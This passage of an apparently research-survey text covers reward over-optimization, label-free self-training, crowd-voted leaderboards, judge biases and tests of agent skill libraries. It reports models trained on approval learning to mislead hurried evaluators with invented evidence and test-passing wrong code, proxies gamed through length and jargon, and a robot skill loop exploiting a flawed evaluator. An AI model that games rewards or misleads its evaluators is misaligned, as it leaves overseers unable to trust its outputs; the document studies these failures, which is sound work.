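That original judge was an existing reward model already trained on preference data, so the solver indirectly learned from that data, despite the "zero data" in the paper's subtitle. Chu and colleagues also stopped training when the benchmark averages began to fall and reported the best version, so the benchmarks were not fully held out. This selection is unlikely to explain a rise of more than nine points on tests with answer keys. The open-ended gains are less certain because model judges graded those tests.

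### Conditions for a real gain

Zhou's loop and Lee and Liang's both used Qwen3-4B to judge its own work, with opposite results. One difference is the quality of the initial answers. Lee and Liang let the model reason at length, and it already solved more than half of the AIME problems, so the judge had more correct solutions to choose from. The model also had less opportunity to adapt to the judge. Lee and Liang generated all the solutions before training, so the judge's weaknesses could not influence them, whereas Zhou trained the model to write answers that the judge would accept. Filtering once reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since choosing among 16 programs produced a large gap in Zhou's programming test even without training. Neither study varied these factors together, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

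For rewards based on agreement, the number of problems matters as well. Shafayat and colleagues trained on a set of just 30 problems without a collapse in accuracy, even though the model ended up giving a single answer to almost every one. It settled on its majority answers, and after that the reward gave it nothing more to learn. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise finds that small datasets prevent collapse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind has no answer key.)

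*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that collapse occurs because problems influence one another during training through the weights they share. Earlier theory considered only the effect within each problem, where training strengthens whichever answer was most common at the start. This helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. In the paper's experiments, removing the component common to all problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse was worse with more training problems and with models whose initial answers varied more.

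*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also reports that reasoning can improve even when the majority answer is wrong, much as R-Zero's scores kept rising while its labels got worse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that errors pointing in different directions can cancel out across a batch of problems, so that only the shared part of the error misleads training. The paper says it is still unsettled when label-free training works, and notes that scores can also rise with spurious rewards or because test problems were in the model's earlier training data. A hidden answer key can confirm that accuracy rose, but attributing the rise to the model's judgments also requires a comparison run with an uninformative reward.

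## Human preference compared with measured correctness

A wedding toast has no correct answer to check it against, so developers ask people which of two toasts they prefer. They use these choices to train models, test them, or both.

### What a preference signal measures

A preference signal records or predicts which of two answers a person would choose. When the task is writing a toast, that choice is close to what the developer wants to know. People are also the right judges of tone and of whether an answer was useful to them. But when someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, their choice between two answers is evidence about safety only if they can recognize the correct one, and people often ask such questions because they don't know the answer.

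Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what a developer wants from what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards. A developer may want a program that works, but training rewards programs that a reward model predicts a hurried person will approve. The reward model may predict approval badly, and people may approve programs that don't work. The second problem mostly disappears when the task is to write a toast, because people's approval is the goal.

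Preferences are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the whole scale in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. People may have no real preference between two stock greetings or two routine factual answers, and they use rating scales differently from one another.

Small differences in preference take many votes to detect. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, it takes about 200 votes to tell a 60% preference from an even split, and about 4,900 for a 52% preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons in large preference datasets have small margins and would need far more judgments than researchers usually collect. A test that finds no preference may therefore have had too few votes to detect a small one.

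### Reward over-optimization

A reward model's score can keep rising after real quality has begun to fall, which researchers call reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to choose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those choices. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because they didn't use the gold model to select those answers, its scores were an outside check on the proxy.

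The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers depart further from the model's usual output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed

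gold reward = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10, the selected answers are no better than the starting model's average.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
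| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10⁴⁴ | 0 |

The last two rows would need an n too large for anyone to run. The largest n in the experiments was 60,000, or a d of about 3.2, and for some proxies the gold reward peaked within that range. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. A similar formula fitted the reinforcement learning results, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

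Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real on average. Such noise shrinks the gain but can't make the gold score fall, so the proxies must have had other errors. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that the errors that matter most are in scoring the best answers. A proxy can be accurate on average and still misjudge the few high-scoring answers that optimization selects.

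### Later tests of over-optimization

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

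The peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99% of the variation, but so did a fit to log M, so the exact square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The theory behind the formula implies that developers should increase the amount of optimization they allow no faster than log M grows. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Like Gao's experiments, theirs measure how far a copy of a judge departs from the original, so they cannot show whether the original was right.

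Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each new round helps less.

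An imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and then a fall. A proxy whose only error is adding five points to every answer still ranks the answers correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other patterns that can occur, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. In one of its examples, changing only the prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had merely imitated the desired wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

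*Better Call Reward* (2026) tests a legal reasoning model against correct answers instead of a gold model. As the proxy reward rose during training, accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 examples, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run.

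### Evaluators misled by a trained model

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval also makes models better at misleading people. They used two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, enough time to read about a fifth of the text at an ordinary speed. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

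For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on public votes comparing chatbots, and another with a reward model based on people's assessments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests, because the students tended to write only two or three simple tests. The table shows people's judgments of each model before and after this training.

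| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the second row, evaluators did worse than random guessing. Lack of effort does not explain the programming result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students tried.

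Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code for the reading task cut each story to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn which answers were correct, but it could still learn to sound convincing.

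The researchers reran the public-vote experiment with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50% even as the reward rose. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing story text. However, when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, while the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

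Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that popular training software often truncates long inputs. They also said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That is a reasonable way to simulate a hurried judge, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the model that had to answer.

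Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, though they found that the code also cut about 30% of the programming problems. The original evaluators had the full passages, so the measurements of their errors still stand. The original study shows that people can approve of a model's answers more often even when the answers are no more correct, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training causes this. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has misled people in real products, a problem related to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

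A model can influence people with plausible arguments even if it wasn't trained on human approval. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) showed that model-written arguments for or against answers to common-sense questions shifted how plausible people found those answers.

### Length, formatting and tone

Model judges can also mistake presentation for quality. In their work on self-play under data scarcity, Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 items, 50 for each of three misleading features: length, formatting and tone. They tested each judge with and without a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. The table shows accuracy averaged across the nine judges.

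| Misleading feature | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so without a rubric the judges as a group had no useful accuracy on these items. GPT-4o-Mini was right on only 24% of the length items, which suggests a strong bias toward the wrong answer. Rubrics improved every judge's accuracy on every feature.

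With only 50 items, a judge's score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so many of the differences between judges could be due to chance. The consistent improvement is more convincing, although all nine judges saw the same items. The researchers also chose items that contained these traps, so the scores do not estimate how often the judges err on ordinary requests.

### Preference models as both reward and test

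*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method in which one model both writes requests, as the proposer, and answers them, as the solver. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-weight model from Meta. A preference-based reward model called Skywork scored the answers. The solver's reward was this score, and the proposer's was the negative of the average score for its request, so the proposer got a higher reward for requests that the solver handled badly.

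In some runs, this contest degenerated into nonsense. With an earlier reward model from OpenAssistant, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was useless. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score to both rewards. A fixed copy of the original model awarded up to seven points for criteria such as a clear request and a helpful, well-organized answer.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Ties counted separately, so a model with no improvement would win about 33% of the time. The self-play model won 40.6%, compared with 40.9% for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing requests. With about 800 requests, the standard error is roughly 1.7 points, so the gain over the original model is well beyond chance, but the difference between the two training methods is too small to distinguish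 them.

Self-play starting from the conventionally trained model raised the overall win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. On Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational questions, wins rose from 23 to 37. Performance fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the proposer tended to generate structured requests.

These results show that GPT-4o also rated the answers produced by training against Skywork favorably, but not that the answers were more accurate or more useful to people. The two models may share a bias. AlpacaEval was also partly a development signal, because its results influenced the choice of reward model. Kuba and colleagues note that higher scores from the OpenAssistant model had not led to better AlpacaEval results, whereas Skywork proved reliable. The abstract of the ICLR version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvements in mathematics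 and coding, where tests can measure correctness directly.

### Crowd-voted leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It converts votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. These scores are a useful outside check on preference for a training loop that has not used the votes, because the prompts are new and the voting is blind. They are a weaker check on facts, since most voters have no answer key.

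The check loses its independence when developers use the votes to choose a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, but they supported their case with a direct experiment, submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

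A 17-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52%, and the margins of error were around 20 points on each score. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 21 points too high by luck alone. Real versions also differ in quality and in how well they suit the voters, which increases the possible gain from selection. The paper's simulation is less helpful, because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions and another gives only about 50 points for 20.

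Access to the site's data is another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. A developer who trains on such data can therefore climb the leaderboard without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

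In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed the feedback and promised improvements, but disputed some of the claims. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also defended private testing. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it was a good thing if testing and data help models satisfy millions of people's preferences.

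That defence makes sense if the aim is to build a model that Arena's voters like, but it doesn't restore the score's independence. Scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not any special fit to Arena voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time.

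Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 2024, though, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Individual voters, identified imperfectly by network address, became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

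Approval rates can therefore stay flat while models improve. By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of about 78% against the average model from May 2023, yet "both are bad" votes were 20.6% of the total, up from 19.4% at the start. Side-by-side comparisons are safer for measuring change, and approval ratings from different months can be compared only with a common reference. Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models to estimate the monthly change in voters' standards, then subtracted it, which cut the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

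### Evidence for the remedies

Wen and colleagues' study offers only indirect evidence that giving raters more time would reduce their errors. They relied on people without time limits to establish the correct answers to the reading questions, but they did not vary the time limit, so their results don't show how many errors an extra ten minutes would prevent. The students put slightly more effort into judging the trained model's programs and still had a higher error rate on them.

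These experiments also provide little evidence that expertise helps raters catch errors. The students could all program in Python, and some had competitive programming experience, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with more skilled raters. Experts may well do better, especially if they can check a claim against knowledge ordinary users lack, but a rater's qualifications alone do not establish that they will notice a particular error.

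The evidence for rubrics is more direct, since they raised every judge's accuracy in the 150-item test. How much a rubric helps depends on who writes the criteria and what information the writer uses. For example, a rubric that rewards clear organization could reinforce a bias towards formatting. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to build rubrics from records of whether an agent completed its task, so that the criteria reflect results as well as fluent writing. Even a good rubric needs a judge that can tell whether each criterion is met.

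The evidence best supports using factual checks alongside votes. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. In the legal experiment, a comparison with correct answers revealed a large loss that the reward did not show. Chandna and colleagues' rerun also suggests that the reward model and the solver need access to the relevant facts during training, although the rerun changed other things at the same time.

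A developer can measure correctness and preference separately by first recording whether each answer is correct, then asking people to choose between pairs of correct answers. Suppose model A is correct on 80% of questions and model B on 70%, but people prefer B's style in 60% of the pairs where both are correct. A single win rate could favour either model, depending on how many errors the voters notice. Separate figures show that B writes more appealing answers but makes more mistakes. When the task is to write a toast, the names and dates may be the only things to check, and developers can rely on people's preferences for the rest.

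## Tests of skill libraries on new tasks

A faulty skill in an agent's library can affect every later task where the agent retrieves it. Most systems therefore run an admission test before storing a skill, much as the gate in self-play filters problems before they enter the training pool.

### What "verified" means

Researchers call skills "verified" after very different checks. A skill may have run without an error, passed a test (often one that the same model wrote), or been approved by a model. Two of the systems in Li's comparison have no check at all.

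Suppose an agent stores a program that adds up a spreadsheet column. The program passes three kinds of check: it runs, it passes the agent's own test on a column containing 2, 3 and 5, and a judging model reads and approves the code. But it skips numbers stored as text, which are common in files exported from other software, so it will give the wrong total for any column that contains them.

Surveys differ on what kind of check Voyager uses. Li lists it as a unit test, while *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists it as self-verification. Self-verification is the better label because GPT-4 both wrote the programs and judged them.

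Correctness is also only one of the things a developer needs to know about a stored skill.

| Question | A test that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the skill correct? | Run it on cases with known results that its author did not choose |
| Does the agent find it? | Count how often a search returns it for tasks that need it |
| Does the agent use it? | Look through records of the agent's work for calls to the skill or steps taken from it |
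| Does it raise success on new tasks? | Run the same agent on new tasks with and without the library |

An agent may ignore a correct skill, or use a skill often and gain nothing from it. It can also pass a task by trial and error without the skill meant to help, as Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillCoach*. They score the agent's choice of skills separately from the task result. The score is twice the number of needed skills the agent loaded, divided by the number it loaded plus the number it needed. An agent that needs two skills and loads one of them plus an irrelevant one scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5, even if it completes the task. They give credit for following a skill's steps only if the record shows the agent carrying them out.

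### Voyager without its critic, and in a new world

Voyager's developers tested several of its parts by removing them. Without the GPT-4 critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer distinct items in Minecraft. Besides keeping faulty programs out of the library, the critic checked whether each program was finished and gave the agent feedback on those that failed. The experiment shows that the whole system needed the critic, but it didn't measure how many faulty programs the critic let through.

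The same difficulty affects newer systems that check skills while writing them. In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a skill, and a second judges it without access to the benchmark's tests and sends back criticism. Removing the second model removes both its criticism and its verdicts. To measure the value of the verdicts alone, researchers would have to keep the criticism and store every skill, whatever the verdict.

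Voyager's test in a new world is better evidence about the library. The developers placed the agent in a fresh world with no possessions and asked for four items it had not been asked to make before: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager had three attempts at each item, with at most 50 rounds of prompting per attempt. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the item. The same agent without the library succeeded in 11 attempts and averaged 26 to 36 rounds.

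The library therefore saved time on every item, and there were too few attempts for the difference between 11 and 12 successes to be meaningful. Success can be judged reliably, since the agent either has a compass or does not. But the count of rounds leaves out the work of building the library, so a developer who needed only four items would have done better without one.

The developers also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent, which had failed all 12 attempts on its own. With Voyager's skills, it succeeded in four. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent practised on websites, turned what it had learned into reusable functions, and then attempted WebArena, a benchmark of tasks written by people. The functions raised its success rate by 31.8% in relative terms, and functions from stronger agents raised the success rate of weaker ones by up to 54.3%. The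 new tasks were on the same websites, so the result shows that practice on a site helps with other tasks on that site.

### Lemmas that later proofs did not use

Mathematics allows an especially strong admission test because software can check proofs. LEGO-Prover, a 2023 system, wrote proofs in the language Isabelle and stored the lemmas, or intermediate results, for use in later proofs. Isabelle checked every lemma, and the library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas. The system solved 50.0% of a test set of competition problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier method.

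Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) re-examined LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. They found no evidence that later proofs used the stored lemmas directly, and they found evidence against the lemmas being adapted as patterns. LEGO-Prover's advantage over plain prompting of the same model disappeared when both used the same amount of compute.

A library can appear to help when it doesn't. Writing and revising lemmas takes many calls to the model, and a plain model could use the same number of calls to attempt more proofs. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts solve it with a probability of 64%, and 40 attempts with a probability of 87%. A system that uses twice the computing can therefore look much better even if the lemmas it stores don't help.

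The result comes from one system tested on mostly unrelated competition problems, which may share few lemmas. Stored lemmas could be more useful in a long mathematical project where later theorems build on earlier ones. Even so, verifying each lemma in Isabelle did not reveal that the library would be useless.

### SkillsBench

SkillsBench (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the effect of skills. It has more than 80 tasks from 11 fields, such as software engineering and healthcare, each with a program that checks the result. Seven combinations of agent software and model attempted the tasks under three conditions: with no skills, with skills that people had prepared for the task, and with skills that the agent had to write itself before starting.

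Jiang and colleagues report that the human-prepared skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while the self-generated ones lowered it by 1.3. The human-prepared skills raised pass rates by 51.9 points in healthcare but by only 4.5 in software engineering, and they made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks.

Neither average is strong evidence about a library that an agent builds up over time. The model wrote the self-generated skills before trying the task, so they were untested and contained only what it already knew. The human-prepared skills, by contrast, fitted their tasks very closely. The three skills for one task, identifying days of flooding at American river gauges, together came close to a worked solution. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that these skills explained how to download the water levels, gave the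 address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days.

Zhu and colleagues went further, for a different purpose, and kept only tasks that agents passed at most 30% of the time without the right skill and at least 40 percentage points more often with it. On their test tasks, the right skill raised success from 16.8% to 67.6%, compared with a rise from 33.8% to 47.2% on the full SkillsBench set. Such tasks are good for testing whether an agent picks the right skill from a crowded library, but they can't show how much skills help in general, because the researchers chose them for their large gains.

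### Search among 34,198 skills

In normal use, nobody gives the agent the right skills for its task. Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 skills from public software repositories and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions, three times each. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
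| Prepared for the task, agent told to load them all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Prepared for the task, agent decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| Agent searches the collection, prepared skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Agent searches the collection, prepared skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

In the hardest condition, Claude scored three points higher with skills than without them. With 252 runs in each condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. The other two models did slightly worse with skills than without them.

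The losses have several causes. Even when given the right skills, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when the researchers added irrelevant ones. Searching caused further losses. The best search method, in which Claude wrote and revised its own queries, placed an average of 65.5% of the prepared skills among its first five results, compared with 47.0% for a single query based on the task description. Kimi loaded skills much more readily than Claude, but telling it to load everything did not improve its results, so loading a skill was evidently not enough to benefit from it.

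Liu and colleagues then let the agent try the task once, judge its own attempt, and rewrite the retrieved skills before the scored attempt. When the collection included the prepared skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no prepared skills, Claude passed 57.7% with no skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with rewritten ones. The agent without skills did not get a practice attempt, so some of the gain from rewriting may come from extra computing, as it did in LEGO-Prover. This is less of a concern for the gain from 57.7% to 61.4%, though searching for skills also uses some computing.

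### SkillAxe's results under different graders

Models might be able to improve skills that they first wrote poorly. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) describes a way to do this without an answer key. An agent does a task with and without a skill, and a language model compares the results. Models also assess whether the skill is likely to come up for the right tasks, whether the agent followed it, and whether it covers the different ways of doing the task. Another model then rewrites the skill.

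One part of the method addresses a common mistake in revising skills. For example, if the agent uses the wrong shade of yellow, either the skill or the agent could be at fault. The system attributes the error to the agent and leaves the rule unchanged if the skill gives an exact colour code, but makes the rule more specific if the skill says only "yellow".

The researchers tested one round of improvement on 77 SkillsBench tasks, with two runs per task and Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent. They graded the results with the benchmark's own tests and with a language model that was given the task and the output files. All figures are percentages.

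| Skills | Passed, model judge | Passed, benchmark tests | Average score, benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Written by a model | 39.0 | 32.5 | 25.8 |
| Written by a model, improved by SkillAxe | 54.5 | 41.6 | 27.3 |
| Written by people | 62.3 | 51.9 | 46.0 |

With SkillAxe, scores rise by 15.5 points in the first column, 9.1 in the second and 1.5 in the third. The average scores have margins of error of eight to ten points, so the 1.5-point rise is no evidence of an improvement. Unimproved skills scored worse than no skills under the model judge, but better than no skills on the benchmark tests.

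The last two columns come from the same tests but measure success differently. An average score can't be lower than the share of runs with full marks, so the 41.6% must include tasks the agent completed only in part or in only one of its two runs. The choice of measure greatly affects the paper's main claim, that SkillAxe closes 47% to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills. It closes about 7% of the gap when measured by average score.

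Gautam and colleagues argue that the benchmark's tests are too rigid and reject good work done in an unexpected way. Their explanation is plausible, and their judge did not see the skills or the tests. But language models also guided the improvement, and a model judge may share those models' preferences. People could help settle the matter by examining the outputs on which the graders disagreed.

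SkillAxe also improved each skill on the same task that later tested it. To test transfer, the researchers built libraries from 200 spreadsheet tasks and tested them on 50 others, comparing cells with known answers. An Excel agent passed 16% of the test tasks without a library, 52% with SkillAxe's 22 skills, and 52% with 69 model-written skills that had not been improved. This is strong evidence that having a library helps. The improvements made the library about two-thirds smaller, but there is no evidence here that they made the agent more accurate.

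Gautam and colleagues report that the agent activated skills at a rate of 35.8% with the small library and 20.0% with the large one. If these are shares of test runs, the agent loaded a skill in about 10 of the 50 runs with the large library, yet it passed 18 more tasks than without a library. At least eight of the extra successes would then have come from runs in which it loaded no skill. The list of skill names and descriptions, which the agent saw in every run, may have helped by itself, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

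### A robot that passed its tests for 123 rounds

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), OpenAI models wrote and revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. People could repair the testing system but could not write any of the robot's skills. The admission test let the system accept improvements for weeks, but the fridge task failed in all 486 attempts over 123 rounds.

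The admission tests were more demanding than most. The system replayed the recorded failure with the new code, then compared the old and new versions in new scenes and on a separate task withheld from the model writing the code. That task was still a development signal because its results influenced which changes were accepted.

A flaw in the evaluator explains part of the failure. For much of the run, it counted a position as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm, but a real arm can't reach every point in such a sphere. The skill for approaching objects came to park the robot at exactly the limit, and hundreds of recorded successes lay within a millimetre of it. The evaluator counted the approach as a success, but the robot then could not grasp the object. The description of the robot's controls also omitted its ability to raise its torso, which would have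 brought the top shelf within reach.

Other weaknesses let changes through with little evidence. When the old version already passed every fresh trial, the new one did not have to do better. About two dozen changes entered the library this way, based on replayed failures that the model had already seen. When the researchers reran trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences did not recur.

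A real improvement could also fail to matter because of the length of the task. Wang gives the effect of improving one step as

gain in task success = (chance of reaching the step) × (improvement in the step) × (chance of completing the rest).

Suppose a better grasp raises that step's success rate from 40% to 80%. If the robot reaches the grasp in 5% of attempts and completes the remaining steps after 10% of successful grasps, overall success rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points. The improvement is hard to detect because only about two in 40 attempts reach the grasp. In round 118, the system accepted a better grasp that had won repeated comparisons in unseen scenes, but no task succeeded in the next five rounds.

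Most of the accepted changes concerned perception, the first step, because most attempts failed there. The robot's vision software could find shelves but could not identify the top one. The coding model compensated by adding geometric rules, until a single skill had 33 adjustable thresholds and about 3,000 lines of code. One version passed every test in round 36 but stopped working when the robot's viewpoint changed. The system later installed models that might have interpreted "top shelf" correctly, but the robot never used any of the eleven models first registered in the final rounds.

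When the evaluator began to report that an object was out of view, the coding model requested software for choosing a better viewpoint, found a bug in it, and produced a working search skill. The robot sometimes completed a simpler task, placing an object in the sink, but mostly because it opened its gripper in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in. Counting only completed tasks would have credited the skills with these accidental successes.

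The study covers one run in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison system, so it can't show how often such loops fail or whether a different model would have succeeded. People also made 113 repairs to the testing system during the study, about two for every accepted skill change.

### Nine of eleven selected skills

A controlled study of text-based tasks had much better results. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Pro revise skills for five benchmarks, such as answering questions from documents and editing spreadsheets. One of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark was impossible, which left 14. In each, the model revised a starting skill for up to ten rounds, and the researchers tested every revision on a validation set. They then tested the skill with the best validation score on separate questions.

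Only 55 of 388 revisions set a new best score. In three of the 14 combinations, no revision beat the starting skill. In the other 11, the researchers selected a revised skill. Nine of these skills raised the test score by 0.5 to 37.7 points, and two lowered it by 0.4 and 6.6 points. The median change across all 11 was a gain of 6.8 points.

The three largest gains came from the spreadsheet benchmark. The starting skill often led the agent to write formulas as text, which left the required cells empty. The revised skills included instructions to write the values, reopen the file and check the cells. This kind of error affects many tasks and has one fix, which a written instruction can provide.

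The worst result shows how validation can mislead. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-5.5's revised skill raised the validation score from 51.4% to 57.1% but lowered the test score from 49.1% to 42.5%. The validation percentages are consistent with a set of 35 questions, which would make the gain two correct answers. Selecting from several revisions can produce a gain that small by luck. On the 106 test questions, the agent answered seven fewer correctly.

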